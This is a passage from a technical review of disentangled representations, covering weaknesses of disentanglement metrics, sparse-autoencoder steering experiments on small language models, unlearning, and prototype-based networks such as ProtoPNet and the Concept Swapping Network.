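In another test, the researchers started from ten factors and built codes that copied only some of them. MCC stayed at 1 even when the code contained only one factor, because their version averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by all ten factors, as in the previous section, would give 0.1.

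The paper's results for D conflict. A proof shows that D stays at 1 in large samples, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight in the average. But according to the caption of one plot, D declines steadily as factors disappear. The software may cause this decline, because tree-based probes often scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the probe cannot predict that factor. The missing factor's column in the importance matrix then contains noise, which lowers D.

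A code can safely omit a factor that its other factors determine. If one factor is the cube of another, for example, the code needs only one of them, and the R² and D scores both reflected this. No metric's score reflected it when a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance.

Extra coordinates are a more common problem, since a pretrained network has far more coordinates than there are listed factors. When the researchers increased the number of coordinates from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, D for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80, even though the code was no less mixed. This is plausibly because a few of the 50 random mixtures of five factors happen to depend mostly on one factor, and the probe can rely on those.

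MCC fell instead when codes gave each factor its own group of coordinates, such as the sine and cosine of a direction. It dropped from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it counts only one coordinate per factor. D stayed near 1 for these codes. In a test with 20 factors and 40 coordinates, both MCC and D still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones, so a moderate surplus of coordinates does less harm.

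### High scores for noise

In the paper, codes of purely random numbers had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples and as many factors as coordinates.

Noise can score above zero because MCC uses the best of many chance correlations. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers varies around zero with a spread of about 1/√n. MCC matches each factor to a well-correlated one of m coordinates, and the largest of m chance correlations is roughly √(2 ln m / n).

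This formula explains why the score is above zero, but not why it is as high as 0.83. The paper's predicted value for this case is 0.48, which corresponds to 10 coordinates and 20 samples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that are poor for small samples. This is hard to accept if the observed value comes from the same setting. With 20 samples of normally distributed noise, a correlation exceeds 0.44 in absolute value only 5 per cent of the time, so the largest of ten is typically about 0.42, and an average of such values cannot reach 0.83.

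The paper also calls MCC unreliable when the ratio of coordinates to samples exceeds about 0.1, but its formula for the MCC expected by chance does not support a fixed threshold. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, the ratio is 0.5, yet the formula gives a chance MCC of only 0.08. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 400 labelled sentences, it gives 0.20. An MCC of 0.3 would be weak evidence in that case, but chance could not produce 0.9.

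R² stayed near zero for noise because the researchers computed it on examples the regression had not seen. D rose moderately when samples were scarce.

| Property | MCC | D | R² | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by correlated factors | no | partly | yes | no |
| Penalises only harmful omissions | no | partly | partly | no |
| Unaffected by extra coordinates | no | no | no | no |
| About 0 for noise | no | partly | yes | partly |

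The paper's most useful advice is to also compute every metric on a random code with the same number of coordinates, factors and samples, and to report both scores. This shows, without any formula, how much of a score chance could explain. The paper also recommends collecting many more samples than there are coordinates and checking whether the factors are correlated. For codes with more coordinates than factors, it recommends using several metrics and comparing the code with one that has equal numbers of both.

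These tests do not cover discrete factors, so they provide little direct evidence about concepts such as blue or triangle. They also do not cover encoders with random outputs, such as those of VAEs. The tests use only constructed codes, so they show how a metric can fail but not how often trained encoders cause such failures.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models are a good test of whether a high score predicts control, because researchers already try to steer them by changing individual parts of their internal codes. A single coordinate of a language model often responds to several unrelated properties. One explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and co-workers studied in small networks in 2022. A network in superposition represents more properties than it has coordinates by giving each property its own direction. For example, two coordinates can represent three properties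 whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one property is present at a time, the values of the two coordinates together identify it, although each coordinate responds to more than one property.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It takes the activations x at one layer of a trained model, maps them to a longer list of features f, and reconstructs the activations from the features. In its simplest form, ignoring some constant offsets,

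f = ReLU(Wx) and x̂ = Vf,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so most features are zero for any given input. Each feature also has its own column in V, which is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. To steer the model, a researcher changes a feature's value, reconstructs the activations and lets the model continue from there.

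Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. People usually check features one at a time, which cannot show whether a feature for one concept also changes other concepts.

### Sentences with four known factors

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts together. Three of the researchers also worked on the study of metrics by Joshi and colleagues. The team generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, and labelled each for four factors, which the paper calls "concepts": voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The team controlled how often positive sentiment and science occurred together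 by repeating some sentences more than others.

They ran these sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations:

- ReLU autoencoders follow the simple form above.
- Top-K autoencoders keep only the k largest features for each input and set the rest to zero.
- Shift autoencoders learn from the differences between the activations for two sentences. In theory, they can identify the concepts that change between the sentences.
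- A fourth kind computes features from distances to stored vectors, which makes it a relative of prototype methods.

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated best with it on the training sentences, then measured the correlation on separate test sentences so that chance matches would not inflate the result. These correlations were moderate. Probes trained with labels clearly did better than the autoencoders until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9. The shift autoencoders kept the same MCC even when the two concepts were completely correlated in training.

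The DCI scores looked much better. D, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of autoencoder, while compactness was low. By these measures, most features responded to one factor and simple probes could read all four factors almost perfectly, but each factor was spread over many features.

Researchers call this spreading "feature splitting". To measure it, the team trained linear probes that could use only a limited number of features. Performance usually levelled off at around ten features, though for ReLU autoencoders it was still improving at 50. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests one reason, based on results on image and text embeddings. In very sparse autoencoders, different features may cover different portions of a concept. One feature might then respond to some sentences about science and a second feature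 to different ones, so neither would detect them all.

The autoencoders' high D may partly reflect their number of features. They had far more features than there were factors, and in the constructed tests D rose for a linearly mixed code under that condition. The original activations had a lower D, but also fewer coordinates than the autoencoders had features. Without a control that has the same number of features, it is hard to say how much of the difference in D comes from better separation.

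### Changing one feature changed several factors

If most features respond to a single factor, one would expect that changing a feature changes only that factor. Mueller and colleagues expected the same, and tested it as follows:

1. For a concept such as science, choose the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it.
2. Set that feature to five times its largest value in the training data.
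3. Reconstruct the activations, adding back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct before the change, so that reconstruction errors do not affect the result.
4. Let the model continue, and use probes on its last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept.

They summarised the result as a selectivity score:

selectivity = |change for the chosen concept| / sum of |changes for all concepts of other factors|

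For science, the sum covers seven concepts: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. The score has no upper limit, and a feature that changed only its own concept would have an infinite score. The table gives the average over all concepts, with the best concept's score in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
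| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally raised the chosen concept, but it also moved others. A selectivity of 0.25 for science would mean that the seven unintended changes add up to four times the intended change, so on average each is more than half its size. Even at the best average selectivity, 0.84, the unintended changes add up to more than the intended one. These figures somewhat overstate the side effects, because a single shift in sentiment counts more than once. If positive becomes more likely, negative or neutral must become less likely.

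The correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data does not explain the low selectivity. Average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. The shift autoencoders' theoretical guarantee didn't help much, as their average selectivity was at most 0.50.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers steered the wrong features. Dana Arad and co-workers had found that the features that detect a concept in a model's input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output. Steering these features had larger effects but was slightly less selective.

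The size of the intervention may matter more. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum produces activations that never occur in normal use, which could cause some of the side effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strong negative steering of three related features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Five control sets of unrelated features, steered just as strongly, produced none in 360 outputs, so that effect was specific to the chosen features. But the control sets made between 8 and 54 per cent of outputs degenerate, compared with 4 per cent for the chosen set, so strong steering can evidently damage text whatever the features represent.

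The test by Mueller and colleagues is also limited to four factors, two small models and sentences from an artificial grammar. It measures most effects with probes rather than in the text the models write. The few printed examples do show some control, however. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with an anecdote about a box of pencils. When steered towards science, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder.

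### Effects that add up can still be mixed

The side effects occurred even though the features barely interacted inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested for interaction by steering two features separately, adding the two changes, and comparing the sum with the result of steering both at once. The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

The mixed code for the toy objects shows how both can be true. Its coordinates are shape + size + colour, shape − size + colour, and shape + size − colour. Working backwards from these sums:

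- Raising the first coordinate by 2 raises size and colour by 1 each.
- Raising the second coordinate by 2 raises shape by 1 and lowers size by 1.
- Raising both raises shape and colour by 1 each and leaves size unchanged.

Additive effects do not show that two features control different things. Any linear code passes a test for additivity, however badly it mixes the factors. Here, the combined effect of changing both coordinates is exactly the sum of their separate effects, but each coordinate changes two factors, and both change size.

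Additivity is still useful because it makes the combined effect of several changes predictable. In the toy code, someone who knows all the effects of each coordinate can adjust the three together so that only colour changes. With the sparse autoencoders, one could try to cancel one feature's side effects by steering others. That requires measuring how each feature affects every concept one wants to protect, which isn't possible for concepts one hasn't thought to list.

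High D is also compatible with poor selectivity because the two concern different halves of the autoencoder. D depends on when a feature is active, which the matrix W determines. The effect of steering depends on the direction that the feature adds to the activations, a column of V, and on how later layers respond to it. A feature may be active only for sentences about science and still add a direction that later layers partly treat as positive sentiment. Feature splitting might make this worse. If ten features normally represent science together, the unwanted parts of their directions may cancel when all ten are active, and changing only one feature would disrupt this cancellation. The experiments do not test this explanation.

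Correlated training data can produce a similar effect in images. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Classifiers for the two concepts learned nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator along the necktie direction also added facial hair such as a moustache.

### Where separation has helped

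Disentanglement may have benefits beyond control of single features, and the evidence for some of them is more encouraging. *FlowComposer* (2026) studies compositional recognition, in which a model must recognise attribute-object combinations it has not seen before. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered performance on every data set. But even with that component, the separation was far from complete. Probes could still predict the object from the attribute's code, and the attribute from the object's, much better than chance. Researchers call this surplus information leakage. On some data sets, separating too aggressively also removed useful information. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) also reports a benefit, finding that classifiers generalise better from a code with separate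 discrete values than from an entangled one.

In medical imaging, a classifier can rely on a confounder instead of the disease, as in the earlier Covid-19 example. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared ways to keep disease and confounder in separate blocks of the code. Models that separated the two well also classified accurately, including on data where the confounder was distributed differently. But rebalancing the training data often gave similar accuracy without consistently separating them. Rebalancing may be enough for someone who knows the confounder and only needs a robust classifier.

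A code can also contain information that only some methods can use. In a small study of skin-lesion images, *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) found that probes could recover information that was largely unavailable to methods that judge a prediction's reliability by distances between codes. The study could not establish whether disentanglement caused this.

The clearest experiment on a practical benefit of disentanglement concerns unlearning, which means removing a chosen area of knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning often damages other knowledge too. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether the damage is smaller when the model represents the two kinds of knowledge separately. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text, with biology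 as the knowledge to remove.

To vary the separation, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology. In one training mode, articles on biology changed only that part, and the model trained on a tenth of the other articles without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. One model never used this mode, and the others used it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. More of this training produced more separation, as measured by three statistical distances between the models' activations for biology and for unrelated text. Most of the increase came between 40 and 60 per cent.

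The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model. They compared the damage to unrelated knowledge at the point where the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | about 4 times | none |
| Pushes the weights away from their original values while training on other text | about 1.3 times | error ranges overlap |
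| Redirects the activations for biology text | about 4 times | the 20 per cent model did as well as the most separated ones |

They also measured damage to neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which is harder to avoid. The first method again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. Damage from the second method followed the same order across models, but the error ranges overlapped. Damage from the third followed no clear order.

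The data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so they cannot explain the differences. The differences could come from the training procedure, but besides changing how separate the activations were, it concentrated knowledge of biology in a small group of parameters, which might itself make that knowledge easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement without changing anything else.

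"Disentangled" also means something weaker here than in the rest of this literature. The activations for biology were further from those for other subjects, but no coordinate had to represent a single factor. A model could separate biology from history and still mix tense with sentiment in its activations for every sentence about either subject.

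## What a prototype is, and what it can stand for

The idea of a prototype comes from psychology. In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch, who then published as Eleanor Heider, found that people treat some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Speakers of different languages, for instance, choose similar shades as the best reds. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* summarises later findings that people usually learn the most typical members of a category first, and that these members share the fewest properties with neighbouring categories. It also describes experiments in which people learned faster and more accurately from typical examples alone than from a wide range.

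### Averages or remembered cases

Psychologists have two rival explanations for this. On the prototype view, people remember an average for each category and compare new things with it. On the exemplar view, they compare new things with all the individual cases they remember. Both views explain why typical members are easy to classify, because something close to the average is usually also close to many remembered cases.

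The two views differ on exceptions. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out the usual formulas. For an item with features x_m and a category with prototype P, the distance and similarity are

d = Σ w_m |x_m − P_m| and s = exp(−c·d),

where the weights w_m express attention and add up to 1, and c measures how finely a person discriminates. The probability of choosing category A over B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). The exemplar model is the same except that s_A is the sum of the similarities to every remembered member of A.

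Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories. Most words in one category resembled "gafuzi" and most in the other resembled "livamo", but "livazo" belonged with the gafuzi words. With equal attention to all six letters and c = 12, the prototype model gives a 0.03 per cent chance of sorting "livazo" correctly, because the word differs from "gafuzi" in five letters and from "livamo" in only one. The exemplar model gives about 82 per cent, because in that model a person can remember "livazo" itself. No setting of the prototype model gets both the exceptions and the ordinary words right.

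Devraj and co-workers concluded in 2024 that people rely more on prototypes once they have forgotten the individual cases. Hutchinson and colleagues reply that people may use only exemplars, and that their memories of these may fade at a constant rate. A model that mixes prototypes and exemplars fits the data equally well, but Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the exemplar-only model because it is simpler.

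Other experiments favour prototypes or find evidence for both, and the dispute remains open. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, the training was meant to encourage memory for specific cases, yet the prototype model fitted 41 of 71 people best and the exemplar model only 14. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned people's brains while they learned two species of cartoon animal. During learning, activity followed the prototype model in some regions and the exemplar model in others. In the final test, they found only the prototype pattern. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* also reports both kinds of representation in one task, but places exemplars in the hippocampus, where Bowman and colleagues had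 found prototypes.

Stammer and colleagues cite this psychology as their inspiration and acknowledge that the dispute is unresolved. The psychology gives some reason to expect that people will find prototypes familiar, but little evidence on whether prototypes separate factors. Psychologists use "prototype" both for Rosch's best red, which is a value of one factor, and for "gafuzi", which is a bundle of six letters.

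### Prototypes in a network

A prototype in a neural network has three parts:

- a stored vector, with as many numbers as the code, or the piece of a code, that the network compares with it
- a function that turns the comparison into a similarity score, usually based on distance
- a decision that depends on the scores, such as which class to predict or which vector to pass to a decoder

The last part distinguishes a prototype from an example picked afterwards to illustrate what a network has learned. Such an example plays no part in the computation, so it may misrepresent the reason for a decision.

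Prototypes also differ in what they stand for:

| Kind | Stands for | Example in the toy world |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-input prototype | a class | large blue pentagon |
| Part prototype | a patch typical of a class | the blue top corner of a pentagon |
| Codebook entry | a recurring local pattern | blue below a slanted edge |
| Concept prototype | one value of one factor | blue |

### Whole images

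Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) classified handwritten digits with 15 prototypes, each representing a whole input, in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their encoder maps the 784 pixels of an image to a code z of 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance ‖z − p_j‖² from the code to every prototype p_j, then scores each digit by a weighted sum of these distances, with learned weights. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, so a decoder can turn it into an image.

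Two extra terms in the training objective keep those images realistic. One pulls every prototype towards the nearest training image, and the other pulls every training image towards its nearest prototype. The network reached 99.22 per cent accuracy on test images, compared with 99.24 per cent for a similar network without prototypes.

Most of the decoded prototypes looked like the digit they counted for. One looked like a 2, but distance from it counted more against a 7 (weight −4.82) or an 8 (−4.14) than against a 2 (−2.69), so someone who saw only the picture would misjudge what the prototype did.

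In a second experiment, the images showed cars and the classes were 11 viewing angles. All 11 decoded prototypes had the same average colour. Li and colleagues infer from this that the network had learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle. These whole-input prototypes come close to concept prototypes, but only because the classes happened to be the values of one factor, viewing angle. A single decoded car still has a colour, so a viewer has to compare several to notice that colour does not matter.

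Researchers still use prototypes for whole classes. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose one recorded situation to represent each action a trained agent can take.

### Parts of images

The best-known prototype network compares parts of images instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own code z of at least 128 numbers. For prototype p_j, the similarity score is

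g_j = max over patches z of log[ (‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε) ],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. Taking the maximum means that the part can be anywhere in the photograph.

Training has three stages:

1. The encoder and the prototypes learn together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the objective pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.
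2. A projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch code from the training images of its species. Chen and colleagues prove that this leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes do not move far.
3. The final weights adjust while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between a prototype and the other species from −0.5 towards 0, so that the network relies less on what a bird does not resemble.

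After the projection, each prototype is the code of a real patch that people can look at. In the terms of the psychological dispute, it has changed from an average to a remembered case.

To classify a photograph, the network multiplies the 2,000 similarity scores by their weights for each species and adds the results. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the species' total. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it, depending on the underlying image network.

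This requires no labels for heads or wings. But the objective discourages prototypes for shared concepts, because it penalises a prototype that closely matches patches from other species. If every combination in the toy world were its own class, a prototype for "blue" would match eight classes, and training would push it towards something found in only one of them. Chen and colleagues want each prototype to be characteristic of its species, but this is a drawback for separating factors.

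### Codebooks

Whole-input and part prototypes belong to classifiers, but a network can also learn prototypes without any classes. The vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced, stores a codebook of vectors e₁, …, e_K. For each encoder output z it finds

k = the j for which ‖z − e_j‖ is smallest,

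and passes e_k to the decoder in place of z. This is discretisation, since the index k now contains everything the decoder receives from z. *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) calls these entries "prototype embedding vectors". During training each entry moves towards the encoder outputs assigned to it, so that, as *Generative Models* (2026) puts it, it comes to summarise a cluster of them. An entry is therefore closer to an average than to a remembered case.

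Van den Oord and colleagues encoded each 128 by 128 pixel photograph as a 32 by 32 grid of indices into a codebook of 512 entries. Each index covers about 4 by 4 pixels, so an entry stands for a local pattern. Such a pattern can mix colour with shape, for example blue below a slanted edge. The training objective rewards good reconstruction whether or not the entries match human concepts.

Using several codebooks does not solve this alone. In another experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole frames from a simulated 3D environment into three indices, each with its own codebook, but nothing in the training tied any codebook to a particular factor.

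Stammer and colleagues try to learn a separate prototype for each value of a factor. Their network has one codebook for each factor and learns from pairs of images that share known factors. Two objects in different shades of blue should then match the same entry in the colour codebook, which becomes a prototype for blue. The toy world needs ten such prototypes, four for shape, two for size and four for colour. If each prototype stood for a whole input, it would need 32, one for each combination of shape, size and colour.

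### "Large blue pentagon" and "blue"

To compare the two kinds, we can give every value in the toy world its own coordinate. A code then has ten coordinates, with a 1 for each value that is present and a 0 elsewhere, and the squared distance between two objects is twice the number of factors on which they differ.

Suppose a whole-input prototype stands for "large blue pentagon". A large red pentagon, a small blue pentagon and a large blue circle each differ from it in one factor, so all three have a squared distance of 2 from it and a ProtoPNet score of log(3/2) ≈ 0.41. The score doesn't show whether the colour, size or shape differs.

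A prototype for "blue" in the colour codebook is compared only with the four colour coordinates. All eight blue objects are at distance 0 from it, and the other 24 are at a squared distance of 2. Turning an object red takes a single change, as in the separated code. With 32 whole-input prototypes, it would first require finding the red counterpart of each blue object.

This works because the colour coordinates were separate from the start. If the coordinates passed to the colour codebook also encoded shape, the codebook's prototypes could mix colour and shape just as badly.

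The prototype for "blue" is also harder to show. The prototype for "large blue pentagon" can be decoded into an image of exactly that, but any picture of blue must also have a shape and a size. A viewer shown a large blue pentagon can't tell whether it stands for the colour, the shape, the size or all three. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty for part prototypes and proposes showing several training patches for each. A small blue circle, a large blue triangle and a small blue square share only their colour, so together they would identify the concept.

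### What a part prototype responds to

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured how ambiguous a patch's meaning is. They trained a ProtoPNet on the same bird species, reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, and then altered the photographs in five ways: shifting the hue, reducing the saturation, reducing the contrast, distorting the shapes in a wave-like pattern, and smoothing away fine texture. They set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the network's codes by the same distance on average.

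A property's importance for one photograph is the prototype's similarity score before the alteration minus its score at the same patch afterwards. If a prototype responds to colour, a shift in hue should lower its score sharply. To get an overall value for a prototype, Nauta and colleagues averaged these differences over all training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many photographs that lack the relevant part would make every property look unimportant.

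Across the 2,000 prototypes, saturation and contrast usually had a moderate influence. The importance of shape, texture and especially hue varied much more from prototype to prototype. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked very similar to one another, but for one test photograph, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

Some prototypes responded to different features from the ones they appeared to show. One showed webbed feet but responded mainly to hue, and its best matches among other species were birds with red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds because it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye. The feature that mattered could also change from one photograph to the next. One prototype depended mostly on shape overall, but it matched some birds because of their hue, texture or contrast.

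Nauta and colleagues do not count how many prototypes are misleading, and many of the explanations they print match what a person would expect. They had no independent record of what a prototype responds to, so they could check the surprising cases only by looking at other matches. The alterations are not fully separate, because smoothing texture can slightly change shape. The study still shows that a part prototype can fail to make clear which factor it stands for, and that similar-looking patches can stand for different factors. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, go further and cite later studies to call the similarity in such models typically unpredictable to humans.

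### The argument in three premises

The case for using prototypes to disentangle concepts combines three claims:

1. Matching inputs to a small set of prototypes gives consistent codes that keep the factors separate.
2. A person who sees a prototype knows what the matching part of the code means.
3. A person can correct the model by acting on its prototypes, for example by forbidding one or adding another.

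The claim about codes covers both consistency and separation. Consistency here means that all blue objects get the same colour index, whatever their shade, and discretisation could plausibly help with that by discarding small differences. Separation is harder to get from discretisation. A single codebook with 32 entries could give every kind of object a consistent index without separating any concepts. Four prototypes for the remainder of shape + colour, as in the scrambled code, would be just as discrete as four prototypes for colour. A fair test must therefore establish whether the separation comes from the prototypes or from something else, such as the pairs of images used in training.

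A prototype is easy to show with a decoder or a training patch. To understand it, though, a viewer must also identify the property that the network uses, and the webbed feet example shows how a viewer can fail to do so. This could happen even if the network's codes separate the factors perfectly, when the pictures don't make clear which factor each prototype stands for.

Correction depends on both of the other claims. Someone who wants a classifier to ignore colour has to recognise which prototypes stand for colours. Forbidding those prototypes, like deleting a coordinate, works only if no traces of colour remain elsewhere. For example, forbidding the prototype for "large blue pentagon" would leave the prototypes for the other seven blue objects, so the classifier could still use their colour.

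## Learning concepts by swapping prototypes between images

Stammer and colleagues based their case for concept prototypes on the interactive Concept Swapping Network (iCSN), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. It learns from match pairs of the 32 kinds of toy object in their Elementary Concept Reasoning data set. They call the trained network CSN before a user has corrected it and iCSN afterward.

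### From an image to 18 numbers

The network turns an image into a code in four steps:

1. An encoder maps the image to a list z of 512 numbers.
2. Three small read-out encoders, one each for shape, size and colour, map z to three lists of 128 numbers. Call the list for one factor φ.
3. Each factor has a codebook of six prototypes, called slots, which are also lists of 128 numbers. The network takes the dot product of φ with every slot p_k of that factor, meaning that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It divides by √128 to keep the products small, then applies a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

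 s_k = exp(φ·p_k / √128) / Σ_i exp(φ·p_i / √128)

4. A second softmax, with a temperature τ, sharpens the result:

 Π_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_i exp(s_i / τ)

The code is the list of all 18 Π values, six for each factor. The decoder receives only these numbers, whereas the decoder of a VQ-VAE receives the matching prototype itself. The last layer of an ordinary classifier also computes a dot product with a stored list, followed by a softmax, so a slot is much like the weights for one class. People find out what a slot stands for by decoding it.

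The temperature τ determines how close the code is to a single choice. At τ = 2, where training starts, even a slot with a perfect match (s = 1) gets a value of only 0.25, compared with 0.17 if all six slots match equally well. Stammer and colleagues report in their supplement that they lowered τ every 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), from 2 to 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and eventually 0.00001. Unless two slots match nearly equally well, the final code is one-hot, meaning that the best slot gets a value of almost exactly 1 and the others get almost 0.

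During training, the network encodes both images of a pair and swaps the six numbers that represent a factor the images share. The decoder must then reconstruct both original images from the altered codes. The reconstruction error is the only signal used to train the encoders, the slots and the decoder together. Besides the images, training requires only the information about which factor to swap.

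### Two shades of blue

Suppose a pair consists of a large pale blue triangle and a small deep blue circle, which share only their colour. To keep the numbers few, let the colour codebook have three slots instead of six. Early in training, the values might be:

| | Pale blue triangle | Deep blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled dot products | 3, 1, 0 | 1.4, 1.6, 0 |
| After the first softmax | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.10 |
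| After the second, τ = 2 | 0.42, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.30 |
| After the second, τ = 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

If nothing changed as the temperature fell, pale blue would end up in the first slot and deep blue in the second. With the swap, this assignment gives a larger error than putting both shades in one slot. Suppose the pale shade is 0.7 on some scale, the deep shade is 0.3, and the decoder has learned to draw these shades for the two slots. After the swap, it draws the triangle at 0.3 and the circle at 0.7, a squared error of 0.16 for each. If both shades used the first slot and the decoder drew their average, 0.5, the swap would change nothing and the squared error would be 0.04 for each. Training on this pair therefore pulls both shades towards one slot and the decoder's output towards medium blue.

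The pull is not absolute, because the network leaves the colour numbers alone in pairs that share only shape or size. There, separate slots for pale and deep blue still improve the reconstruction. Suppose both shades are equally common, partners are random, and the network swaps colour for half of all images. The best decoder with two blue slots then draws 0.6 and 0.4, for an average squared error of 0.03, slightly less than the 0.04 for a single slot. (Without any swapping, two slots would reduce the error to 0.)

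The swap therefore strongly discourages splitting blue between two slots, but only a shortage of slots rules it out. With four slots for four colours, two shades of blue could each have a slot only if two other colours shared one, which would give a much higher loss. Stammer and colleagues deliberately provided more slots than they needed, and they report that a network can spread one colour over several.

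### Swapping without prototypes

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2018) used swapping before this network did, in *Dual Swap Disentangling*. They split a continuous code into blocks and swapped the block for an attribute that both images shared. With unlabelled pairs, they swapped a random block, decoded the results, encoded them again and swapped the block back. On handwritten digits, a version without the swaps on unlabelled pairs produced hybrid images almost identical to the originals. Feng and colleagues concluded that its block for the digit's identity also contained the angle.

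Ge, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of leakage in *Zero-shot Synthesis with Group-Supervised Learning*. Their network also swaps continuous blocks, and they trained it on images of letters that varied in letter, size, font, font colour and background colour. They then trained a separate classifier to predict each factor from each block. From the block for font colour, the classifiers predicted the font colour correctly every time, but they also predicted the letter correctly 70 per cent of the time and the size 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time for the letter, which had 52 options, and 33 per cent for the size.

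Yet the same network recombined attributes well, and its images were much closer to the correct ones than those of the four other methods tested. This is probably because a reconstruction error penalises surplus information only if the decoder uses it. If the colour block also contains the letter but the decoder reads the letter from the letter block, the swapped images are still correct.

The number of slots in a block limits how much extra information it can hold. In the toy world, the colour block needs four of its six slots for the four colours, and the other two can add at most half a bit about anything else. The size block needs only two slots, so with three slots for each size it can hold another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, most of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four shapes. Stammer and colleagues did not repeat Ge and colleagues' test, so there is no direct measurement of what each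 block reveals about the other factors.

### Accuracy on 32 kinds of object

Stammer and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs that shared one or two of the three factors, and used 2,000 further images for validation. They ran every method with five random seeds and compared the network with four kinds of VAE:

- **β-VAE:** learns from single images.
- **Ada-VAE:** learns from pairs but has to guess which coordinates the images share, as in the method of Locatello and colleagues.
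- **VAE with known factors:** learns from the same pairs as the CSN, is told which factor they share, and averages the two images' distributions for that factor.
- **Cat-VAE:** has the same information and also averages, but its code consists of three categorical distributions with six values each.

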